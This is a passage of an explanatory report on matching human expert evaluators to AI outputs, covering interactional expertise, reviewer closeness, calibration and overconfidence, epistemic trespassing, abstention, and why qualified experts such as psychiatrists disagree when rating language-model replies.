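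By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year and wanted to know how far his expertise had faded. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second game, in which nine people answered eight questions. Markers who weren't shown the names scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total per person was 32. The "informed" social scientists in the table knew Collins's work on the subject. The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational wave physicists.

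| Who marked | 3 gravitational wave physicists | Collins | 3 astronomers | 2 informed social scientists | Physicists' lead over social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 other gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 10 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| 2 physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 0 |

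The physicists' marks put Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers, who had attended seminars on the subject for years. The last column matters more for choosing evaluators because it shows how well each group of markers could tell people who knew the field from people who didn't. Collins's marks separated the two as widely as the physicists' marks did, while the marks from the social scientists with no connection to the subject did not separate them at all.

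Collins seems to have succeeded as a judge without the producer's skill, but he had spent decades on a single specialty. The two physicists from other specialties, optics and particle physics, had far more training in physics than he did, yet they separated the groups by only four points, and one of them marked almost at random. The groups were tiny, and two markers could easily differ by chance. Still, the pattern suggests that an evaluator can manage more easily without the ability to do the work than without long contact with the specialty.

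### Catching a specialist's mistakes

Someone who answers questions well enough to pass as an expert may still fail to notice what is wrong in other people's answers. Collins, whose own answers specialists scored 25 out of 32, marked physicists' correct answers as wrong on a question about the noise that engineers avoid by building a detector underground. He believed that the main problem was the changing gravitational pull of air as the wind moves it, which was the accepted view around 2000. Physicists had since found that effect to be small and become more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. Collins discovered his mistake after many inquiries, and his fluency had not revealed it.

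In an earlier argument, in 2000, Collins challenged LIGO's director, Barry Barish, over whether the team understood noise well enough to build the full-size detectors. Barish replied that a smaller prototype had already reached the required noise level and that longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked why the large machines then also needed a technique called power recycling, and whether it could add noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered the noise a hard engineering problem, not a threat to the project. Collins had found a real gap in the argument, but Barish had to decide how much it mattered. Collins and Evans accept that interactional expertise is "not a sufficient basis" for such decisions in nearly every case, because the responsibility belongs to the scientists, not because an outsider could not understand the issue.

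Collins also lacked some of what specialists use to reject bad work. For *Rejecting knowledge claims*, he sent a dozen gravitational wave physicists a professional-looking paper arguing that LIGO could never work. Ten replied. None of them planned to study it further, and only one said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds. The others went by signs such as an unfamiliar journal, an author who mostly cited himself, and a kind of attack on relativity that physicists had long since stopped taking seriously. Of the eight signs that Collins lists, he could confidently use only the last. But five of the eight concern the author, the journal or the author's earlier papers, and an evaluator has none of these when the author is a language model. Specialists may therefore lose part of their usual advantage when they judge AI outputs.

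Interactional expertise may be more useful for setting traps. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several language models to write up a fictitious LIGO discovery that Collins had devised, a merger between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of ten. Only one or two of the models pointed out that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system. Collins had planted these errors himself, so the exercise does not show that he would find one he was not expecting.

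The same researchers gave a chatbot ten fringe papers on the fine-structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetism, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists gave its fluent answers marks at or near zero out of ten, whereas most of the unmodified chatbot's answers earned between 7 and 10. The researchers assume that the fringe answers would convince non-specialists, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

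*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) tested judges directly, using descriptions of an everyday skill, crossing a street. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists (who teach blind people to get around) and 136 other sighted people judged whether each description was genuine. On descriptions of crossing while blind, the blind judges had a sensitivity of 0.94, where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.68 for the specialists and 0.44 for the other sighted judges. Judges with those sensitivities and no bias towards either answer would be right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time.

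So the mobility specialists fell between the practitioners and the outsiders, as Collins and Evans would predict, although their lead over the outsiders could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The judges may also have relied on length rather than expertise, because the genuine descriptions were nearly twice as long as the imitations. Arsal and colleagues also ran the reverse task, in which judges had to tell sighted speakers from blind imitators. Blind judges had a sensitivity of 0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, while sighted judges had 0.67. This is more surprising, since blind people in earlier imitation games passed as sighted much better than sighted people passed as blind, presumably because they hear sighted people talk all their lives. Different people took part in the different studies, but the contrast is a reason not to choose evaluators by how well they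 talk about a subject.

### Whether the closest expert is the best judge

If long contact with a specialty makes a better judge, the evaluators who work closest to an item's subject should judge it best. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how closeness affects scores in a real competition for research grants on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 medical researchers about 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between evaluator and proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

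Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Researchers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. After adjusting for each evaluator's general severity, scores rose by 0.86 points from the closest pairing of evaluator and proposal to the most distant, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 for all scores. Because the assignment was random, better proposals cannot explain the difference.

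Boudreau and colleagues argue that close experts give lower scores because they see more of a proposal's faults. They considered whether evaluators were marking down their rivals instead. But scores fell steadily with closeness, without a sharp drop among the nearest evaluators, and the effect was no stronger for novel proposals, which would presumably be the most threatening. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no independent measure of quality, so they can't show that the lower scores were more accurate. Close evaluators' scores also varied as much as distant evaluators' scores, which counts against the explanation because better-informed judges might be expected to vary less.

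The choice of evaluator also affected which proposals ranked highest. Ranking proposals by only their closest evaluators' scores moved each one an average of 31.8 places from its full-panel rank. This is a large change, since two unrelated rankings of 150 items would differ by about 50 places per item on average. Some of the change must come from using fewer scores per proposal, which makes any ranking less stable. Evaluators also gave markedly lower scores to the most novel proposals, an apparent error, and the study found no significant difference between close and distant evaluators in this respect.

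Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found the opposite bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees favoured proposals in their members' own areas. Proposals that cited members' work were more likely to win funding, but the decisions on them also tracked quality more closely, as measured by later citations. Li concludes that members' better knowledge of their own areas improves decisions slightly more than their bias harms them. Choosing only impartial reviewers could therefore lead to worse decisions.

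NIH reviewers' scores help predict how research turns out. In *Does peer review choose the best science?*, a study of grants from 1980 to 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications among funded projects. But citations are an imperfect check on reviewers' bias, because scientists may cite work for the same reasons that reviewers favour it.

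The two grant studies do not necessarily conflict. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH committees know who the applicants are and discuss proposals openly, while the evaluators in their study worked alone and did not see applicants' names. Specialists may be harsh towards anonymous work and generous towards colleagues. Harshness could also spread if evaluators see one another's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical scores than to raise it after seeing favourable ones, and it made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators were intellectually close to them.

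A broad evaluator should do as well as a narrow one on an item that meets all four premises, and on parts of a specialist item, such as the doxorubicin total, once someone has supplied the limit. Where nobody has written the test down, the evaluator needs long and recent contact with the specialty, and the scores will then reflect the specialist's severity as well as their knowledge. If cardiologists score a system's heart plans and general physicians score the rest, the system could look worse at cardiology merely because of who marked it. A developer can reduce this problem by having the same people score every system under comparison, or by adjusting for each evaluator's severity and distance from the item. Favouritism is harder to remove. Evaluators can't favour an AI output out of friendship with its author, but they may still favour one that recommends the treatment on which they built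 their careers.

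## How well experts know where their competence ends

A developer with every kind of specialist on call can still send an output to the wrong one. Someone has to notice that judging the output requires knowledge the evaluator lacks before it can be reassigned. The developer's staff rarely know enough to notice, so this tends to fall to the evaluator. A cardiologist who receives the pregnant patient's treatment plan sees a heart patient on familiar drugs, and nothing in the plan marks where a question about her heart becomes a question about the fetus. Letting evaluators choose their own items is a weak remedy, since Larrick and Feiler report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance.

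### How to score confidence

An evaluator is perfectly calibrated if 90% of the verdicts they are 90% sure of are right, 80% of those they are 80% sure of, and so on. Plous explains in the textbook chapter *Overconfidence* that checking this takes hundreds of judgements. Average confidence can match average accuracy even when an evaluator is poorly calibrated. For example, someone who is 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the rest is 80% sure on average. If they are right 80% of the time in both halves, the averages match, but they are too cautious in the first half and too confident in the second.

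The Brier score measures how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches whether their verdicts are right. If an evaluator gives a probability f that a verdict is right, the score for that verdict is (f − x)², where x is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator's overall score is the average over all verdicts. A perfect score is 0, and an evaluator who always says 50% scores 0.25.

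Take an invented expert who is 90% sure and 90% right in the home field, but 80% sure and only 60% right outside it:

- Home field: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09
- Outside it: 0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.024 + 0.256 = 0.28

Outside the home field, this expert does worse than someone who says 50% every time. Most of the decline comes from knowing less, since the score would still be 0.24 if the expert admitted to being only 60% sure. But a developer who hears "80%" may well accept a verdict that they would know to check with someone else if they heard "60%".

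The invented expert follows a common pattern. Plous describes an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants were right 53% of the time but 68% confident on average. Across several such experiments, overconfidence was greatest when accuracy was near chance, and people often became underconfident when accuracy was above 80%. The scale causes part of this pattern, because someone guessing between two options cannot report less than 50% confidence and so can only err upwards. Whatever the cause, an evaluator's stated confidence is least trustworthy on the subjects they know the least about.

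Reading more can make experts more overconfident. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists and some students, a four-part case study of a troubled man and asked them the same five-option questions after each part. After the first part they answered 26% correctly and were 33% confident. Their confidence grew with each part but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'. An evaluator reading a forty-page AI output might grow more confident in the same way.

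### Weather forecasters and physicians

A chart by Plous shows that weather forecasters predicting rain were almost perfectly calibrated, while physicians diagnosing pneumonia were far too confident. *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995) reports that when the physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, only 20% of the patients had it. These 90% estimates have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. In another study that Dawson reviews, experienced physicians put the average chance of a strep infection in adults with sore throats at 62%, when the true rate was 8%.

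These physicians were all working within their field, since they routinely treat coughs and sore throats. The forecasters' advantage probably comes from feedback and practice. They state probabilities as part of their job and soon learn whether it rained. Physicians may never learn whether they were right, because cost or ethics often keeps them from ordering the test that would settle the diagnosis. Fear of missing an illness may also raise their estimates. Dawson cites evidence that people overstate the likelihood of an outcome they would regret overlooking, and an evaluator looking for unsafe outputs might do the same.

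Physicians do better on some questions. In emergency rooms, their estimates of the chance that a patient with chest pain was having a heart attack were generally well calibrated, though estimates between 30% and 70% were too high. Calibration therefore varies by task, as accuracy does, and a developer can't assume that someone who is well calibrated on one kind of item will be well calibrated on another.

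Training and feedback help people judge their own accuracy, but only on some tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) taught people to state better probabilities, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A study of medical interns, *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, found that feedback helped only on easy cases. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy without feedback and 22% with the more informative kind of feedback. On hard cases, it accounted for only 1% or 2%, whatever feedback the interns received.

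Confidence also falls too little as cases get harder. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), participants diagnosed seven cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. On the easiest case, 70% were correct and the average confidence was 7.2. On the hardest, only 35% were correct, but the average confidence was still 6.3. A developer who saw only the confidence ratings would have had little warning that accuracy had halved.

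### Claiming to know things that do not exist

People can also feel familiar with things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the made-up terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual financial knowledge. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who rated themselves highly in biology overclaimed in biology. Warning participants that some of the terms were made up did not weaken the relationship.

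Those results are correlations, but one experiment, described in *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015), tested the cause. The researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more expert and then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist. A developer who gives recruits an easy qualifying test and then calls them "our experts" might produce the same effect. Language models sometimes invent drugs, theorems and references, and an evaluator may let one through if it seems familiar.

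The participants considered themselves knowledgeable, which is different from being an expert. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) comes closer to testing people with real training. It asked people how well they could explain various topics, had them write full explanations, and then checked whether they still rated their understanding as highly. People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics they had picked up through life, but they overrated their ability to explain topics related to what they had studied in depth, and were surprised by how little they could write.

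Fisher and Keil attribute this to forgetting: people remember having mastered a subject but do not notice how much detail they have lost. If that is right, the riskiest items for an evaluator may be those in neighboring fields, or those in the evaluator's own field that they last studied years ago. A cardiologist would presumably decline a question about bridge design, but may remember enough obstetrics from medical school to feel able to answer one about pregnancy. However, having a degree is not the same as current practice, and Fisher and Keil measured the illusion by how people revised their own self-assessments, without independently grading their explanations. Their method does suggest an easy precaution, having evaluators write out their reasons before they state how sure they are.

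### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. He argues that experts who notice they are doing this should usually lower their confidence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

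Most trespassing is less obvious than Pauling's, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. What wiped out the dinosaurs is one, since the evidence comes from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Answering a hybridized question reliably takes enough evidence and skill from each field it draws on.
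2. An expert in one of the fields usually lacks the evidence or skill of the others.
3. An expert who realises this therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless there is also good reason to think that the gap does no harm.
4. Experts rarely have such a reason.

The expert should therefore usually either learn the other field or give confident answers only to questions wholly within their own.

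Much of the argument depends on premise 4, which Ballantyne defends by examining three excuses an expert might give. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but this is hard to know without knowing the field. The second is that evidence from the home field already settles the matter, but then it is odd that qualified people still debate it. The third is that skills carry over from one field to the other. Against this, Ballantyne cites research on transfer, including a study in which historians and high-school students interpreted documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Historians of America did best, followed by other historians and then the students, so skill transferred, but only partly. Skills can also transfer where they should not. In another study, about three-quarters of the middle-school students gave a number when asked the age of the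 captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats.

The excuse about conclusive evidence is stronger in AI evaluation than in scholarly debate. A cardiologist who sees that a plan exceeds the lifetime limit for doxorubicin can reject it without knowing any obstetrics, because one fault that serious is enough. Approving the plan, however, amounts to saying that no expert in any field would object to it. Ballantyne's argument therefore applies more to an evaluator's approvals than to their rejections.

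In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to assign intellectual territory to particular groups, and complains that Ballantyne never considers whether trespassing has systematic benefits. Both points have some force. Specialists might use such borders to shut out justified criticism, and an outsider may see a fault that everyone inside the field has learned to ignore. But a developer can set an expert's scope by test results instead of professional borders, for example by testing a cardiologist on obstetric items.

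A more serious difficulty for matching is that the argument only affects experts who realise they are trespassing. Ballantyne expects that many won't, because they lack the knowledge they would need to recognise their mistakes. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a study in dermatology, reached a similar conclusion about physicians' confidence. Telling evaluators to be modest will therefore have the least effect on those who don't realise they are trespassing.

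Other people may be able to tell when an expert has strayed outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise a witness who is doing this from credentials and track record. It also argues that witnesses do not avoid trespassing just by saying they are not speaking as experts. Developers can likewise check an evaluator's record on similar items, and they should not count a verdict as expert just because the evaluator attached a disclaimer.

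Ballantyne does allow conditional claims. A cardiologist can properly say that a plan is safe for the patient's heart provided that an obstetrician approves the replacement for lisinopril. This is more useful than a vague disclaimer because the developer learns what knowledge is missing and whom to ask for it.

### When specialists barely beat outsiders

The best-known evidence against relying on narrow specialists comes from political forecasting. For a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, according to an account quoted by the blogger ayjay (2010). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and forecasters rated the likelihood of each (Jason Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). In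 their own subjects, specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that leading scholars were probably no better at reading new situations than attentive newspaper readers.

Some reviewers exaggerated the result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it never showed experts doing as badly as dart-throwing chimps. The same researchers also scored a smaller set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead and covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and whose borders would change. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

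| Questions | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always answering 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.15 |

All the scores are far below 0.25 because the events were rare, so the last column is a fairer benchmark. The specialists had a clear lead on nuclear weapons and none on borders. The groups were small, with 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists. The researchers identified specialists from the forecasters' own descriptions of their work.

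The nuclear forecasts are also some evidence against the idea that outsiders don't know their limits. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The two groups were nearly equal on calibration, at 0.002 for the specialists and 0.003 for the others. Almost all of the specialists' lead came from being better at picking out the countries that would go nuclear. The calibration figures are coarse, though, because forecasters answered in steps of 10% and 65% of their answers were zero.

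These forecasts have unpredictable outcomes and slow feedback, like the tasks on which Shanteau found that experts perform poorly. Extra knowledge of a country's politics helps little if a war or a sudden death can make the prediction wrong. The outsiders were also well informed, so the study did not compare specialists with ordinary people.

Some AI outputs are predictions of this kind, such as how a new law will work, and a developer may gain little by hiring a narrower specialist to judge them. But Tetlock's results give no reason to think that an attentive newspaper reader could check the doxorubicin dose, which depends on existing facts that an oncologist knows.

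### Letting evaluators say "cannot judge"

The simplest protection against trespassing is to let evaluators decline an item. Whether this makes the remaining verdicts more accurate depends on which items they decline. Suppose the invented expert receives 100 items, 70 from the home field and 30 from outside. If the expert judges them all, 63 of the home verdicts and 18 of the outside verdicts are right, for an accuracy of 81%. Declining all 30 outside items leaves 70 verdicts, 90% of them right. If the expert recognises only half of the outside items and declines those, 85 verdicts remain, about 85% of them right. Declining 30 items at random would waste the expert's time and leave accuracy at 81%.

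Evidence is mixed on whether experts decline to judge the items they would get wrong. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a European study of facial melanoma, high-confidence readings were 76% to 80% accurate in all four experience groups. Less experienced readers could apparently tell when something they had learned applied to a case, so accepting only their confident readings would have worked fairly well.

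Residents in internal medicine were much worse at telling when they needed help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, they wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting these cases as "cannot judge" would have removed nearly two-thirds of the total and raised accuracy on the rest by only about six percentage points. But wanting to look something up is a milder step than declining to judge, so an explicit "cannot judge" option might have better separated the cases they got wrong from those they got right.

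Evaluators who are paid per verdict lose money when they decline to judge, so they may guess instead. Guessing can lead them to reject good answers, which distorts estimates of a system's accuracy. A developer could award one point for a right verdict, subtract three for a wrong one and give zero for declining, so that answering raises the expected score only for someone with more than a 75% chance of being right. Such penalties can discourage careless guessing, but they can't correct a mistaken belief about one's own knowledge. The invented expert, who is 80% sure outside the home field but right only 60% of the time, would still answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per item. In an experiment that Plous describes, 13 of 19 participants agreed to gamble on answers they rated at least 50 to 1 likely to be right, and 12% of those answers were wrong.

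A developer can plant items to test whether an evaluator declines to judge when they should. For a cardiologist, the developer could mix treatment plans whose only serious fault concerns the fetus with heart treatment plans whose faults are known. The developer would measure both how often the cardiologist declines the obstetric plans and how often they needlessly decline the cardiac ones, because someone who declines everything would score perfectly on the obstetric plans alone. The developer can also ask for a best guess on each declined item. If those guesses are right as often as the evaluator's ordinary verdicts on comparable items, the evaluator is not detecting their own limits.

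A few planted items from outside an evaluator's field are too few to measure how reliably the evaluator declines such items. An evaluator who declines 14 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted items also need to look like the real ones, because evaluators easily decline obviously foreign items, and the serious failures are on items that look familiar.

Recent research on abstention has mostly tested AI systems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measures whether language models decline unanswerable questions and finds that reasoning models fail at this, which matters where a developer uses a model as the evaluator. *PhantomBench* (2026) measures how often models answer questions about concepts that do not exist. To help check the scoring, people labelled whether the model had declined in 300 AbstentionBench responses and 120 PhantomBench responses. Those labels do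 not show whether a cardiologist would decline an obstetric question, and no comparable test of human evaluators seems to have appeared by late 2026. PhantomBench's measure would suit such a test well, since a developer could give evaluators outputs about invented drugs or theorems and count how often they approve them.

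## What disagreement among qualified experts means

Evaluators often don't notice when an item is outside their expertise, so developers commonly send the same item to two or three of them and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, an evaluator may be judging outside their field, in which case a narrower specialist could settle the disagreement. But some disagreements would remain however well the developer matched evaluators to the item.

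### Four sources of disagreement

Two physicians might disagree about the pregnant patient's treatment plan for any of these reasons:

| Source | Example | Whether a narrower scope helps |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One physician doesn't know doxorubicin's lifetime limit | Yes, if the error comes from a lack of specialist knowledge and not from haste |
| Missing information | The plan omits her past doses, and each physician assumes a different total | Slightly, because a specialist is more likely to notice the omission |
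| Ambiguous item | The developer asks whether the plan is "safe" without saying for whom | No, the developer has to rewrite the question |
| Different standards | One physician accepts more risk to the fetus in order to treat the lymphoma | Only by choosing people who already share a standard |

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes a different scheme, by Aroyo and Welty, which traces disagreement to the content, the guidelines or the annotator. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) pairs each source of disagreement it identifies with a remedy, such as retraining people who don't follow the instructions or clarifying instructions that are ambiguous. A developer who treats every disagreement as an evaluator's error may replace evaluators when the problem is the question.

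Errors in the AI answers seem to contribute to only a minority of disagreements, at least on everyday requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large datasets in which people compared pairs of AI answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers classified a sample of disagreements from each, allowing more than one cause per disagreement. Differing tastes about length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, unclear requests in about a fifth, and factual errors or broken outputs in 14% and 24%. Errors probably cause more of the disagreement on specialist items than on requests for recipes and gift advice.

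Asking the people who disagree can reveal the source of their disagreement. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their differences. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and marked answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

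Missing information appears to divide physicians more than real medical uncertainty does. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases where a separate panel had found nothing uncertain about the question, and on 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled. They split on 28.0% where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Perhaps physicians who know the evidence is unsettled agree that a good answer should admit it.

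But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that judging within one's specialty made any difference, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had received. On average, only 42% of those cases came from the inferred specialty, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

Asking experts to judge outside their field can create disagreement that has nothing to do with the output. In a test for *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, answered "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. Agreement among the three was much higher on the other 19. A "cannot judge" option would have kept the 22 neutral answers from looking like disagreement.

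### How many evaluators an item needs

Even excellent evaluators will sometimes disagree. Suppose two evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts judge each item as correct or incorrect and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items (0.81 + 0.01) when each is right 90% of the time, and on 62.5% (0.5625 + 0.0625) when each is right 75% of the time. Two experts can therefore be highly accurate and still disagree on almost a fifth of items. A majority vote of three such experts raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, or from 75% to 84.4%.

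For numerical scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average over k evaluators when a single evaluator has reliability r. It is the same formula that gave the reliability of a physician's score over several cases:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), or equivalently k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If r is 0.295, reaching 0.8 takes ten evaluators, since 0.8 × 0.705 / (0.295 × 0.2) = 9.6. If r is 0.087, it takes 42, since 0.8 × 0.913 / (0.087 × 0.2) = 42.0. The formula assumes that the additional evaluators resemble the ones already measured.

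### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, measured both reliabilities. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it. The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

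| Criterion | Reliability (ICC) of one psychiatrist | ICC of the average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.8 | Gap between highest and lowest psychiatrist's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 | 1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 | 1.24 |
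| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 | 0.40 |

Jafari and colleagues report that the three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned those topics. On average, though, replies about hallucinations were slightly more disputed. A rating's average distance from the psychiatrists' mean was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. These differences are small on a five-point scale.

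In interviews, the psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave high marks to most replies that would not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive the person away before they sought help. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and wanted the model to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

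Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate but incompatible philosophies, so neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve the disagreement. That is partly right, because averaging can't settle whether an AI system should have to announce that it isn't a professional, and averaging a 4 with a 2 gives a 3 that represents neither psychiatrist's view. But averaging does make the scores more repeatable. For all criteria together, reliability rose from 0.27 for one psychiatrist to 0.53 for the average of three, and averaging about 11 would bring it to 0.8. A developer who wants to know which replies psychiatrists prefer on average can find out by hiring more of them.

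Three raters are also too few to show how psychiatrists in general disagree. Only one rater represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effects of a philosophy from that person's habits. The raters differed in other ways too. For instance, A was a child psychiatrist with four years of experience, and B was an adult psychiatrist with 13. An average of psychiatrists' ratings may describe the typical psychiatrist quite well if most are somewhere in the middle, but it may describe a position that nobody holds if the profession is divided into distinct camps.

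Some of the disagreement about boundaries seems to come from an ambiguous criterion. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care, while a 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that suggests seeing a therapist but never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A gave credit for the suggestion, and psychiatrist C marked the reply down for the missing statement. If the researchers had asked about the role statement and the recommendation separately, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both, leaving only the question of how much each should count.

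The statistics also make the conflict look sharper than it was. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If two people gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though nobody ranked the replies in the opposite order. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, but also to 92% of all replies, so C's boundary scores contained little information about which replies were better.

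C gave high scores on the two harm criteria, and a 5 on the published scale means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered the replies safer than the others did. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the scores as a sign that C found the replies especially dangerous, which is another problem for the case that C's philosophy is coherent.

The interviews also suggest that missing information contributed to the disagreement. B pointed out that raters had to imagine who was receiving each reply and might imagine different people. A fuller description of the user could reduce that disagreement even if no one changed their principles.

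### Agreement on other questions

Clinicians can agree fairly well about suicide risk when the questions are specific. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom showed signs of suicide risk. Three clinicians independently completed a 30-item form on each conversation, and their answers determined a rating on each of five aspects of safety. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time.

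It isn't clear which feature of the study produced the higher agreement. These clinicians read whole conversations instead of single replies, chose among four labels instead of scoring on a five-point scale, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, so they may have shared its standards from the start. Still, in 27.5% of the disagreements between two clinicians, one rated the conversation as best practice and the other as having a high potential for harm.

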